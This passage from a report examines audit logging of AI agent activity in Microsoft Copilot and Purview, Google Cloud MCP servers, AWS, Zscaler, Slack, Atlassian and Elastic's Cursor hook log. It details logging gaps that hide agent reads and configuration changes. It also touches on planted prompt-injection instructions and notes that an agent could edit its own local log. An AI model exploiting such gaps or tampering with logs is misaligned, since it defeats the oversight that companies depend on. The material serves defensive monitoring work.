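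Purview can also show the text of a Copilot interaction beside the audit record, in its tools for monitoring AI use. Microsoft describes this as an attempt to retrieve the text, which can fail. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes an entry that lists a user, a time, an app and files, but no prompt. Either the text never reached Purview or the person looking lacks permission to read it. Purview has no text to display for users without an Exchange Online mailbox.

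Administrators used to be able to fetch the stored messages with a script as well. In spring 2026 one such script no longer worked, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* (2026). Microsoft had blocked access to hidden mailbox folders through Graph, the interface that programs use to read Microsoft 365 data.

The text and the audit record can expire at different times, because a company sets the retention of the text separately. In Microsoft's example, a policy keeps messages for 30 days and then deletes them. If a user deletes a prompt after ten days, eDiscovery can still find it until the 30 days are up, and it is then permanently deleted, typically within a little over a week. A legal hold stops the deletion. A company can also set retention to zero days to avoid keeping what staff type, in which case its audit records would contain identifiers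 for messages that no longer exist.

Copilot also keeps "memories", details it saves about a user for later conversations, in another hidden part of the mailbox. Deleting a prompt does not delete any memory Copilot derived from it. In May 2026 davidrobbins wrote that retention policies did not apply to memories. Redmond (2026) reported in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* that by October Microsoft was changing this.

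### Microsoft's own assistants, custom agents and outside apps

Purview also records the use of AI that Microsoft didn't make. The type of record, the price and the storage of the text depend on whose AI it is.

| What the person used | Type of record | Cost of the record | Text of prompts and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | CopilotInteraction | Included | Kept in the mailbox |
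| Microsoft's other assistants, such as Security Copilot | CopilotInteraction | Included | Only with a policy that captures content |
| An agent built in Copilot Studio | CopilotInteraction in Microsoft's example | Included | Kept in the mailbox |
| An outside AI app that the company has deployed and registered | ConnectedAIAppInteraction | Pay-as-you-go in some cases | Only with a policy that captures content |
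| An outside AI app that staff use on their own, such as public ChatGPT | AIAppInteraction | Pay-as-you-go | Only with a policy that captures content |

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, often without programming. Microsoft classifies these agents inconsistently. Its definition of ConnectedAIAppInteraction covers "custom-built" Copilots, but its worked example of a Copilot Studio agent in Teams has the type CopilotInteraction. A search for everything custom agents did for Alice should include both types, as well as TeamCopilotInteraction, which Microsoft uses for the agent that takes notes in Teams meetings.

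Pay-as-you-go records appear only after an administrator turns on billing, and the charge depends on how many records Purview takes in. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) gives a limit of 180 days for records from Microsoft's own products, or 365 with the more expensive E5 licence. If a company has not turned on the paid records and a salesperson pastes its customer list into a public chatbot, Purview has no record of it, although that may be the most likely way for the list to get out.

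Microsoft records conversations with Copilot Studio agents only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence, and it leaves out some of the channels where people can talk to an agent. It also warns that one action can produce several events, so the number of rows is a poor measure of how many actions people took.

None of these record types gives one row per tool call. Microsoft records individual tool calls in a newer, separate stream of telemetry, which Copilot Studio agents send automatically to Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents. In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent about the weather in Seattle. One event records the question and another records the answer. A third records the tool call, with the tool's name ("msnweather:CurrentWeather"), the arguments ("Seattle, WA", in Celsius), the result and an identifier for the call. The tool call and answer events both include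 the identifier of the event that started them, so a reader can reconstruct the sequence without guessing from the times.

If the coffee-machine company had built its sales agent this way, the stream would show that the agent read customer 1182's record, unless Microsoft redacted the number as sensitive data. Microsoft redacts such data in messages and in tool inputs and outputs, and it truncates long messages, inputs and outputs. It sends no telemetry for sessions without a sign-in, agents that serve several organisations, or agents whose names are longer than 42 characters. An agent called "Brandt Hotels Complaints and Repairs Assistant" would be four characters over the limit, and nobody reading the log would have reason to suspect the name. Purview's screens for observing agents also require Microsoft's E7 or Agent 365 subscription.

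Some agents in Agent 365 have their own accounts, and auditors search for them as they would for a person. Microsoft says it audits these agents' interactions with tools and other agents, but it supports eDiscovery only for interactions between agents and humans. An investigator could therefore learn that one agent had contacted another but be unable to read their exchange through eDiscovery. The audit events described on the same Microsoft page record only how, when and where someone used the AI and which files it accessed. They don't include the text of prompts and responses, although the page says these are "captured in the unified audit log".

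### File accesses missing from the log

All of this depends on Microsoft writing every record and filling it in correctly, which it did not do for part of 2025, and probably for longer. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had read the file.

Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes file access without any log entry. heise online's news report *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes an event that lacked the file's name. The last two agree that Copilot's use left some record, and they are probably closer to what happened. The gap is just as serious for an investigator, because a record that lists no files looks exactly like the record of a question that needed none.

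Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* is Korman's own account. He found the flaw by accident while testing a product that depended on the log, and he concluded that other customers' logs had probably lost entries without anyone intending it. He reported the problem the same day. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would go out on 17 August and that he could publish a day later.

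Korman asked when Microsoft would assign the flaw a CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track a vulnerability. Microsoft replied that it gives CVEs when customers need to take action, and that it would apply this fix itself. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy. Microsoft then said that only flaws rated "critical" qualify, and that it had rated this one "important". Korman accepts that this second reason fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy.

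According to Korman, Microsoft said on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers. The claim that it never notified them rests mainly on that call, and the heise report and the incident database both rely on his account. Microsoft's reasoning makes some sense for a flaw that lets an attacker in, since an automatic fix removes the flaw, but less for a gap in a log. The fix could not restore the missing file names, and customers unaware of the gap would go on trusting the old records.

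Before Korman's report, Michael Bargury, a founder of the AI security company Zenity, had shown the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. An empty list of files in a record from before 18 August 2025 is therefore weak evidence that Copilot read nothing. With a 365-day limit, Microsoft's log no longer contains those records, but companies that exported them to a SIEM or for a court case still have them, and nothing marks them as unreliable.

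After the fix, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros repeated the test, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed. The copy in the user's mailbox now listed them too.

### Administrative events that did not appear

Researchers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found a different gap in the same log. While studying how attackers could misuse Copilot Studio, they noticed that some changes to an agent's settings were not logged. They then created a new agent, changed its settings in ways that Microsoft documents as logged, and waited 24 hours for slow records to arrive. Four of the documented events were missing (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026).

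| Event | What someone had changed |
|---|---|
| BotAuthUpdate | How users sign in to the agent, including whether they have to |
| BotAppInsightsUpdate | The agent's link to App Insights, a monitoring service that can log its conversations |
| BotShare | Who inside the company can use the agent |
| BotPublish | Which version of the agent is live |

The four matter more in combination, because someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous visitors, turned off its conversation log and published it without the audit log showing any of these steps. The conversations that followed would also have been missing from the audit log, since Microsoft creates a CopilotInteraction record only for users who have signed in.

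Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks, rated it "important" and fixed the logging by 5 October. On 15 October Datadog confirmed that all four events now appeared. Microsoft said the logging of a fifth event Datadog had reported was as intended, and changed its documentation to match.

When Datadog reran its tests in November, two of the four events did not appear: those for sign-in settings and App Insights, the two that an attacker would most want to keep out of the log. In December Microsoft said that another fix was due by 15 January 2026. On 16 January Datadog saw one of the two events some of the time. On 2 March Microsoft said that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. When Datadog published its findings on 10 March, both events were still appearing only occasionally or not at all.

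Both companies may be accurately describing what they saw, since a fault that comes and goes, or affects only some customers' systems, could look absent from Microsoft's side. *Copilot Studio Auditing* (sachinajjaplar, 2026), a February 2026 post on Microsoft's own forum, gives Datadog some outside support. It reports that after a change to an agent's sign-in settings in a test system, the log recorded a change to the agent's icon. A single post is weak evidence, but a mislabelled event would explain why a search for the right name would find nothing. Microsoft's current list of events also omits the prefix "BotUpdateOperation-" from the name of the App Insights event Datadog tested, so an alert that matches the full name could miss it.

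### No second record to compare

Both gaps were found by people who already knew what the log should contain. Korman knew that Copilot had read a file because he had just read Copilot's summary of it, and Datadog's researchers knew which settings they had changed. An ordinary customer has only the log, so they can't tell whether an event is missing from it or never happened.

A separate service-side record might have exposed the missing files, but the service that Copilot reads is often Microsoft's too. When Copilot reads a SharePoint file for Alice, Pistachio explains, the log shows the Copilot interaction instead of the file-access event that would appear if Alice had opened the file herself. Korman thinks this is the right design, because Alice didn't open the file, but it means that when the interaction record omitted a file, no ordinary access event revealed the omission. The read also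 happens inside Microsoft's cloud, so the customer's own network equipment probably has no trace of it. Chaining the entries with hashes would not have exposed either gap, because a chain protects only the entries in the log.

Other records can partly fill gaps in the audit log. Someone who read a reply full of contract terms in the mailbox, then found no contract in the audit record, could have noticed that a file was missing from it. That comparison requires eDiscovery access and a reason to look, and Microsoft writes both records. For Copilot Studio, Datadog Security Labs suggests searching sign-in logs and general activity logs to find out who was using the tool while events were missing. Those logs can show that someone was working on agents that afternoon, but not that the person removed an agent's sign-in requirement.

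Customers can also run a smaller version of the researchers' test. Bertram recommends sending Copilot one harmless, made-up prompt and then looking for it in Purview, and customers can do the same with a change to a test agent's settings. They have to repeat the test, because a company that checked Copilot Studio's log in mid-October 2025 would probably have found all four events, but by mid-November two of them could have stopped appearing.

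## Google Cloud: logs kept by the service that is called

When an agent calls another company's service, the service can keep a record independently of the agent's maker, and an investigator can compare it with the maker's own record. Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents out databases and computing, keeps such records for its remote MCP servers. Google Cloud's *Use the BigQuery MCP server* lists ChatGPT and Claude among the applications that can connect to one of these servers.

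### One log per service, sorted by permission

Each Google Cloud service writes its own log rows, so there is no single list of everything that agents did. Google Cloud files the rows for MCP calls under the service's name followed by "/mcp". BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large tables, has its MCP rows under "bigquery.googleapis.com/mcp" and its ordinary rows, which cover queries from both people and agents, under "bigquery.googleapis.com". A search for one exact name won't return rows filed under the other. An investigator also has to work out which services the agent might have called, and Google Cloud offers more than 50 MCP servers.

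Within a service, the type of permission that a call needs normally determines the category of its row.

| Permission type | What the call does | Category of log | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIN_WRITE | Changes settings or structure | Admin Activity | On; customers can't turn it off |
| ADMIN_READ | Reads settings or structure | Data Access | Off |
| DATA_READ | Reads the customer's own data | Data Access | Off |
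| DATA_WRITE | Changes the customer's own data | Data Access | Off |

Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* lists BigQuery as the exception, whose Data Access log is always on, apart from a few related services.

These categories don't reflect how much harm a call can do. In a Google database service other than BigQuery, the default logs would probably record an agent deleting a whole database, because that changes the structure. They probably wouldn't record an agent blanking every customer's phone number, which changes only data.

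Google turns off Data Access logs for MCP by default because they "can be quite large". A customer can turn them on by enabling DATA_READ for the service "Google Cloud MCP servers", and may have to pay for the extra storage. The reason is fair, since an agent can make dozens of reads to answer one question. But the servers themselves are on by default. When Google announced its 50-odd servers, it described every Google Cloud service as "MCP-enabled by default" and promoted the audit logs for forensic work on what agents had done. An agent still needs permission to call the tools, so the servers don't expose data by themselves, but a company could easily grant that permission without anyone remembering to turn on the logs.

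An administrator can turn the log on for a whole organisation, and the owners of individual projects then can't turn it off. (A project is Google's unit for grouping resources and bills.) Administrators can also exempt accounts, such as those for internal testing, so that their reads aren't logged. If a company exempts an account and later lets an agent use it, the agent's reads could go unrecorded even though the log is on.

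### One read in BigQuery

Suppose the coffee-machine company keeps its sales database in BigQuery, and Alice's agent needs the entry for Brandt Hotels. The agent doesn't know how the database is laid out. It lists the tables, checks the columns of the one called "customers", and then runs a query for customer 1182. With the MCP log left at its default, Google would record the three tool calls like this:

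| Tool call | BigQuery's own log | MCP log by default | MCP log if switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| list_table_ids | Nothing | Nothing | A row |
| get_table_info | Nothing | Nothing | A row |
| execute_sql_readonly | Rows for the query and for the read of the table | Nothing | A row |

The first two calls leave nothing in BigQuery's log. According to Google Cloud's *BigQuery audit logs overview*, listing tables and fetching a table's details are among the methods that produce no audit rows. Google leaves out methods that are very frequent, have little audit value or already appear in another log. Here, records of the missing calls would show what the agent looked for before it read anything. If the agent had also checked the columns of a salary table without querying it, only the MCP log could have a row for that.

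BigQuery usually writes one row when a query starts and another when it ends, plus a separate event, TableDataRead, for the table it read. Google Cloud's *BigQueryAuditMetadata* lists the fields, which include the query's text, the tables it used, the number of rows it produced and any labels. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, queries through the read-only MCP tool always get the label "goog-mcp-server: true". So even with the MCP log off, an investigator could tell that this query came through MCP and that Alice didn't type it into BigQuery herself.

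Under Google's general rule, a call that needs both an ADMIN_WRITE permission and a data permission goes into the Admin Activity log. A BigQuery query needs both, but Google lists it under Data Access, so someone who follows the rule could look for it in the wrong log.

BigQuery's log doesn't contain the data that the query returned. This hardly matters for customer 1182, because the customer's number is in the query. But if the agent had searched for every hotel whose name contains "Brandt", the log would have the search term and a row count of 3, and the manager would have to run the query again to learn which three hotels it returned. By then someone might have renamed or deleted one. The count includes only the rows in the result, so a query that averaged the debts of 500 customers would have a count of 1.

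A company can have Google record the contents too. Model Armor, an optional service that screens prompts and responses for attacks and sensitive data, logs the entire payload when the company turns on its logging. Google warns that this can put sensitive information into the logs.

A count of read events can also miss repeated queries. If Alice's agent runs the same query again in the afternoon, BigQuery may answer from cached results without reading the table again, so it writes no TableDataRead event. The count is then one, although the agent has received the customer's details twice. The rows for the second query do have a field that shows the answer came from the cache.

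All of this depends on BigQuery's log being always on. If the company stored the same table in Spanner, another Google database, with the default settings, neither the database's own log nor the MCP log would record the read.

### Which project holds the rows

Google writes an MCP Data Access row to the project whose data the agent read. Suppose the customer table is in the project "crm" and the agent runs its queries from "sales-agents". The MCP row would be in "crm", so the team that runs the agent could search "sales-agents" and wrongly conclude that the agent had made no MCP calls to that table.

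BigQuery's own rows are probably split between the two projects. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to audit logs in BigQuery*, a project's logs cover only the resources directly inside it. The rows about the query are in the project that ran it, and the event for the table read is in the project that holds the table. The owner of "crm" would see that an agent had read the customers table, but would need access to "sales-agents" to see the query text.

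The split causes more trouble when the projects belong to different companies. If the repair firm's agent queried the table from the firm's own project, Google might redact the firm's project name and the caller's identity from the coffee-machine company's log. Reading Data Access rows also requires the Private Logs Viewer role, because the general Editor role isn't enough.

### Whose account appears in the row

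Google identifies the actor from the credential sent with the call, so the way the agent was set up determines whether the log can be used to trace the call to Alice.

| The agent's credential | Account in Google's row | Does the row lead to Alice? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's own sign-in | Alice's | Yes |
| A service account | The service account's | Only if she alone uses it |
| An Agent Identity acting for Alice | The agent's and Alice's | Yes |

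With delegated access, Alice signs in and gives the agent the same access she has. Google Cloud then attributes whatever the agent does to her. Her name is easy to find in the logs, and a reader can tell the agent's reads from her own by the "/mcp" in the service name or the label on the query.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Google recommends a separate identity for agents in live use, partly so that a company can limit what the agent can reach and distinguish its actions in the logs. For example, a company can limit an agent with its own account to the one table it needs, while an agent that uses Alice's sign-in can read everything she can. But if Alice and eleven other salespeople use the same agent through one service account, the log shows the same actor for all their reads. Nobody can recover Alice's name from Google's log, because Google never received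 it.

Google can also record which key the program used to authenticate as the service account, according to Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.audit*. That would help show who made a request if the company had issued each person a separate key. If the whole team shared one key, the company would need the agent's own record to find out who had asked for what. If the team used the agent through ChatGPT, the company would have 30 days to fetch that record.

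Agent Identity, a newer kind of account, is meant to let customers limit what an agent can do and still identify the person it acts for. Each agent gets its own account, which other programs don't share by default, and Google Cloud records both the agent and the user who delegated the work. Google presents it as an option for agents that run on Google Cloud. It can't supply a person's name when an agent acts on its own behalf, as a nightly job might.

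Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, warns its customers about the same problem. Its audit log records every use of a tool through its MCP server, with the tool's name, the action and the user. If an organisation connects with an API token (a stored key) instead of each person's sign-in, the events contain the account behind the token and may not show which person used the outside AI tool. Administrators can block connections that use such tokens.

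### How AWS, Zscaler and Slack record calls

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, records activity in customers' accounts with a service called CloudTrail. In a sample row from AWS for a call to its MCP server, the event is "CallTool" and the tool is "call_aws". The row has an exact copy of the arguments, the text that came back, an error flag and a session identifier. It also has a field for who made the request, which can be a person's user account or a role. If people share a role, the field doesn't show which of them made the request, and the same is true of a shared service account.

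One tool call can set off several operations inside AWS, and CloudTrail can record those too. For the MCP server of Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio, a product for data work, AWS logs both the call to the server and the operations the tool then runs. An agent's log normally couldn't show these operations. AWS adds the mark "CalledViaAWSMCP" to ordinary log rows for operations that came through an MCP server. An administrator can also use this mark in a rule that lets people, but not agents, delete files.

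CloudTrail is on from the day a customer opens an account, and AWS says that recent activity on its MCP server appears in CloudTrail's event history. There is some reason to doubt this, because the sample row has the category "Data", while AWS (2025) describes the history as 90 days of management events, a different category. A harmless test call would show whether the activity appears there.

The network-security company Zscaler offers an MCP server that customers run themselves to let an agent work with their Zscaler settings. The server's log is off until someone sets an option. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* describes two lines for each call once the log is on. In the example, the first line contains the tool, "zia_list_locations", and its arguments, including the name "HQ". The second contains the time the call took, 342 milliseconds, and the summary "15 items".

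Zscaler never logs full responses, to keep its log files easy to compare and stop them from becoming copies of the data. It masks any argument whose name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential". The rule checks only names, so it would mask an argument called "keyword" but leave a password typed into a description unmasked. The documented log lines have no field for the user, so if several people shared one copy of the server, its log could show that a firewall rule had been changed but not who changed it.

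Slack's audit log has a separate action for each kind of MCP call. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists eleven, such as an AI app searching public and private content on behalf of a user. The log would therefore show that Alice's agent had searched, but the description of the action mentions neither the search words nor the messages found. OpenAI's sample row for a Slack search includes the search words but no tool name, so a company with both records could learn more than from either one.

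The eleven actions don't cover everything an agent can do through the server. Slack also provides tools for scheduling messages and uploading files. Uploads may appear under Slack's ordinary file action, but the list has no obvious action for scheduled messages, so an investigator who searched only the MCP actions for messages sent by agents could miss the scheduled ones.

| Log | What one row stands for | Actor | Arguments | Results | On by default? |
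|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery's own log | The start or end of a query, or the read of a table | The account behind the credential | Text of the query | Number of rows | Yes, always |
| AWS CloudTrail | A tool call, or an operation inside AWS | A user or role | Exact copy | Text, in the sample | CloudTrail is; tool calls need a test |
| Zscaler's MCP server | Half of a tool call (two lines each) | None | Yes, some masked | A short summary | No |
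| Slack | A tool call | The user | None described | None described | On Enterprise plans |
| Atlassian | A tool call | The user, or the token's account | None described | None described | Yes, on all plans |

Google's MCP log isn't in the table because Google's guide covers the name and category of a row but not whether the row includes arguments and results. This matters little for BigQuery, because BigQuery's own log includes the query's text.

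### What the service never receives

A service can log only what reaches it, and the prompt normally doesn't. If Alice's agent looked up customer 1182 because it followed an instruction someone had planted in a Slack message, the query and its row in BigQuery's log could be identical to those that resulted from Alice's own request. Telling the two apart would require a record from the agent's side.

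Some agents keep a log automatically. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the log of an agent that investigates faults in a company's cloud systems. The log has separate events for model calls, tool use with its inputs and outputs, and a person's decision to approve or reject an action. All events from one conversation share an identifier.

Slack's audit log can sometimes link an action to a conversation because Slack runs its own agent. When Slackbot edits a document for someone, the log row lists Slackbot as the acting agent and includes identifiers for a message and its thread. As Slack describes them, rows for calls from outside agents have no such link. Slack requires outside agent products to use a registered app with a fixed identifier, so it can identify which product made a call but not what the person asked for.

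BigQuery also can't record the agent's calls to other companies' services. Its log would contain the read at 10:03 but not the Slack search before it or the email afterwards. Even if the company's mail also ran on Google, the email wouldn't appear in BigQuery's log, and an investigator would have to know to search the mail system as well.

BigQuery can record where data goes if it sends the data there. The log of an export includes the address of the files it writes, and the log of a query includes any table in which BigQuery stored the results. A tool call instead returns the data to the agent, up to 3,000 rows at a time. BigQuery's log would be the same whether the agent quoted one line of customer 1182's entry to Alice, pasted the whole entry into the email to the repair firm, or never used it.

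## Elastic's own log of its developers' coding agents

BigQuery can log a read because the read happens inside BigQuery. A coding agent does much of its work on a developer's laptop, where it opens files, edits them and runs commands without sending a request to any outside service. Elastic had given hundreds of developers Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, before it realised that it had no record of what the agents did. Its information-security team built a log in spring 2026. Elastic described the project in *13 million tool calls*, published on its security site, Elastic Security Labs, on 11 August 2026.

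After an attack, the team would need to know whether a person had typed a command or an agent had run it, perhaps following instructions that someone had planted in a file it read. Security software on the laptop can't distinguish the two, because the agent works under the developer's account and inside programs the developer started. The team also wanted to search for agents that had read private keys, and to learn which MCP servers its engineers used, because it regards each server as a third party whose tools give it access to a developer's conversation.

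Cursor's own audit log didn't help. It covers sign-ins, roles, API keys and settings, including changes to MCP servers, but according to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* it never contains prompts, agent output or code. Cursor tells customers who want to log development work to use hooks. In *Platform-level audit trail for agent tool call proposals and user approval decisions*, a request on Cursor's forum, a customer complained that Cursor kept no searchable record of the calls its agents proposed or whether users accepted them.

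### How a hook writes a row

A hook is a point in an agent's loop at which the agent product runs an outside program, before or after an action. When Cursor's agent wants to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the steps are roughly these:

1. Cursor pauses and starts a program that the customer chose. It hands the program a description of the event, with the command, the conversation, the model and the user's email address.
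2. The program replies "allow", "deny" or "ask". The last of these means that the user should confirm.
3. If nothing stands in the way, Cursor runs the command.
4. Cursor starts the program again, this time with the command's output and the time it took.

Elastic attached one script of about 280 lines to 13 such points. They cover sessions, shell commands, MCP calls, file reads and edits, failed calls, and sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). Each time it runs, the script adds one line to a file on the laptop. Elastic Agent, which is a log collector despite its name, was already running on the company's machines. It sends each new line to Elasticsearch, Elastic's search database. The script deletes local files after 30 days because the copy in Elasticsearch is the lasting one.

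Elastic's sample row comes from step 1, just before a command runs.

| Field | Value in the sample | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 2 June 2026, 09:14:31 UTC | When the hook fired |
| user, email | "adeveloper" and an email address | Whose agent it was |
| host | "macbook-dev42" | The laptop |
| agent, ide | "cursor"; "cursor-cli" | The product, here in its command-line version |
| model | A placeholder | The model that chose the command |
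| session_id | A short code | The conversation |
| hook_event_name | "beforeShellExecution" | Which hook fired |
| tool_name, command | "Shell"; "npm test -- --watch=false" | The tool and its argument, a command that runs a project's tests |
| file_path, mcp_server | Empty | Used for files and MCP calls |
| outcome, duration | Empty | The command hadn't run yet |
| raw | Abridged | Cursor's original description of the event |

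Each row records one firing of a hook, and a single tool call can fire several. A successful shell command should fire three of Elastic's hooks: one before it runs, one after, and a general one that follows any successful tool call. A successful file read should fire two. The log therefore has many more rows than tool calls. The article has "13 million tool calls" in its title but 13 million tool-call events in its text.

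According to Cursor's programmer reference, *Hooks*, the general hook receives a call identifier, but the hooks that run before and after a shell command don't. Someone who wants to know whether a particular test run succeeded therefore has to match the command's rows by session, command text and time, much as with OpenAI's connector rows. Cursor also sends an identifier that changes with every user message. It could group everything the agent did in response to one request, but Elastic didn't make it a separate field.

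### Fields at the top level

The first version of the script logged only the user's identity and Cursor's original description of the event. All the data was there, but it was nested up to three levels deep in a layout that depended on the hook. For one type of event, a command's text was under "raw, tool_input, command", and for another it was under "raw, command". Anyone charting commands had to know both places, and the team found building dashboards this way miserable.

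Elastic then extended the script to copy the tool's name, the command, the file path and the MCP server into top-level fields in every row. The original description stayed in the "raw" field. This was useful later because Cursor updates often change what its hooks send, and the raw field captured new items before anyone had decided what to do with them.

The team tested the script on one laptop for about six weeks, then deployed it to the whole company in May. Within a week the log held nearly a million events. After two months it held over 13 million, from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users, or about 240 events per user per day, weekends included. Cursor's command-line version produced nearly a fifth of the events, far more than Elastic would have guessed from the number of installations. Automated jobs can also use that version, so some of those events may have occurred with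 no person at the keyboard.

File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. Elastic had expected more commands than reads, and concluded that agents spend most of their time reading the company's code before they act. The ratio comes from counting log rows by tool name, and one call may leave several rows. If a read leaves two such rows and a command three, the ratio of calls would be about six to one, so reads would still outnumber commands.

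### Two of the queries

One query looks for agents that touched passwords or keys. It selects rows whose file path ends in ".env" (a settings file that often holds passwords) or ".pem" (a common format for keys and certificates), or whose file name is "credentials", and counts them by user, machine and file, with the highest counts first. Elastic narrowed the pattern because an earlier version matched any path containing the word "credentials", including those of planning documents.

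The result is noisy because agents often read .env files to find connection settings. Elastic uses the result to learn what is normal. If a machine usually has about four such reads a day, twenty in an hour from folders outside the project are worth investigating.

The query doesn't filter by type of event, so it counts an edit to a .env file as a read. It also searches only the file-path field, which is empty in the sample row for a shell command. It would therefore probably miss an agent that printed a key with a command such as "cat server.pem". A search of the command field would find that agent, but it would miss a program that opened the key on its own.

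The other query finds which MCP servers the developers use. It counts the calls and distinct users for each server named in the log and lists the most widely used first. Before that, Elastic's list included only the servers people remembered to mention. The query found more than 300, and 86% of them had only one or two users each. A security team that reviewed only the popular servers would have missed about 260.

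Some of the 300 may be the same server under different names. Cursor's hooks identify a server by its name in the user's settings file. If two developers connect to one Slack server and call it "slack" and "slack-work", a count based on those names would show two servers with one user each. Merging such duplicates would lower the total, and probably the 86% too.

Elastic also has a query for commands that download a script from the internet and run it immediately, and one that lists every command an agent ran on a given machine. Its query language returns at most 1,000 rows unless the user raises the limit, so Elastic advises treating a result of exactly 1,000 rows as incomplete.

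### Observing instead of blocking

Cursor presented hooks in 2025 as a way to block unapproved commands as well as log what agents do, and its *Security and Privacy Hardening* lists them among the firm controls that customers should add to best-effort ones. Elastic used hooks only to observe, because it wanted a record without disturbing anyone's work and expected developers to uninstall anything that slowed them down.

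The script had to use hooks that can block actions, because the hooks that fire before an action carry the most detail. At four of the 13 points (shell commands, MCP calls, file reads and the start of a sub-agent), Cursor waits for a reply, even if the customer never intends to refuse. The script therefore replies "allow" before it does anything else, so the agent carries on even if a full disk or wrong file permissions prevent the script from writing to the log.

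If the script crashes before it replies, Cursor allows the action by default. A customer can change this for each hook with a setting called failClosed, which blocks the action when the hook fails. Cursor recommends the setting for security-critical MCP hooks. Elastic kept the default, reasoning that a bug in the script would at worst leave a line out of the log and wouldn't hold up an engineer.

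A hook's "allow" doesn't override Cursor's own approval prompts, and Cursor enforced only "deny" at the time, according to a reply in *The cursor hooks did not execute as expected*, a thread on Cursor's forum. A developer who had set Cursor to ask before each command would still be asked. A row written before a command is therefore good evidence that the agent tried to run it, but the developer may have refused. Cursor can report a refusal to the hook for failed calls, so an investigator should also look for a row from that hook.

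The choice to observe has an obvious cost: a destructive command goes ahead, and its row does nothing to stop it. A less obvious cost is that a lost row leaves no sign. Two faults during the rollout produced silence without any error. Cursor split the script's path at spaces, so a script in a folder called "Application Support" never ran. Cursor also read its hook settings only at startup, so the deployment tool reported success on machines that recorded nothing until someone restarted the editor. (Cursor's current reference says it reloads the settings automatically.)

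Elastic recommends measuring such failures, and it used the events for failed tool calls to notice when hooks misbehaved after an update. That works only if the script still runs well enough to write a row, but Cursor's own figures could provide an outside check. Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference* lists a count of completed tool calls that a company can break down by user and, for some types of hook, an event that records an outcome such as "failed" or "timeout". If Cursor counted 400 calls for a developer last week and the hook log has none, the script has failed, someone has removed it, or the developer is using a machine that doesn't have it.

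A company could log everything and block only a few kinds of command. Cursor lets a customer restrict a hook to commands that match a pattern, such as those that contain "curl", a tool for sending and fetching data. Elastic says it may add targeted controls later.

One advantage of observing before blocking is that the log shows which rules would be tolerable. Judging by Elastic's data, even a sensible-sounding rule, such as one against reading .env files, would interrupt agents all day. But the hooks block nothing while a company is only observing, and a single bad command can do serious damage. I expect the right choice depends on what the laptops can reach. A bad command can do more harm on a laptop with keys to a live customer database than on one that can reach only test data.

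### What the log keeps about staff

A log of every command and every opened file is a detailed record of how each engineer works. Elastic compares it to a log of the internet addresses that a company's computers look up, which is useful in bulk but sensitive for any one person. It took three precautions. The script collects what Elastic calls metadata, such as the command line, the file path and the tool's name, and leaves out file contents, prompts and the model's replies. Only the small team that runs the system can read these fields, although the general security staff can search Elastic's other logs. Before the rollout, Elastic also published an internal page explaining what it collected, who could search it and why. Elastic reports that staff asked about edge cases but nobody objected to the idea itself.

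Metadata can also reveal content. A command line can include a password, a customer's name or the text of a message, and Elastic doesn't mention masking commands. File names can be revealing too.

Cursor gives the hook a file's full contents before the agent reads it, and a command's full output after it runs. Elastic says that the raw field in each row carries Cursor's original description and that the script doesn't log file contents, so the script must remove those contents first. The word "abridged" in the sample is consistent with this. But because the raw field captures whatever Cursor adds, it could also capture new content before anyone has considered the privacy implications. A company that copies the script should check some of its own raw fields before it promises staff that it isn't collecting their code.

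In April 2026, Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* described how the same security team collects events from Anthropic's agents. Niemi's settings for Claude Code turn on the text of prompts and the details of tool calls, which Anthropic leaves out by default, so that an investigator can see what the user asked for as well as what the agent did. An Elastic developer's prompts could therefore end up in a security log if typed into Claude Code, but not if typed into Cursor. A company using GitHub's Copilot can do something close to what Elastic does with Cursor, because GitHub offers a setting that ties agent activity to a user without collecting prompts, responses or tool content.

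### Where the coverage ends

Elastic says it can't see the developer's prompt or the model's reasoning, and lists this alongside the general limit that a log can cover only the events an agent's maker exposes. Cursor, however, has hooks for submitted prompts, finished replies and the model's reasoning, and Elastic chose not to attach its script to them. This protects staff, but it means that Elastic's log, like a service's own, can't be used to tell whether a developer's request or a planted instruction led to an action.

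Elastic also left out the two hooks for Tab, the Cursor feature that suggests code as a developer types. Tab reads files too, so if it opened a file containing a key, that wouldn't appear among the agents' reads.

A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, edit the script, or change the local file before the collector sends it. An agent running under the developer's account could presumably change that file too. To detect tampering, Elastic looks for machines that are still active but have stopped sending events, and compares the log with a separate inventory of machines that have Cursor installed. These checks would expose someone who switched the log off, but not someone who deleted a single line from the file.

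Elastic had no management software for its Linux workstations, so it used Cursor's console to send them a command that contains the whole script and installs it the first time a hook fires. The console reaches only people signed in to the company's Cursor account, so the log also misses developers who sign in with a personal one.

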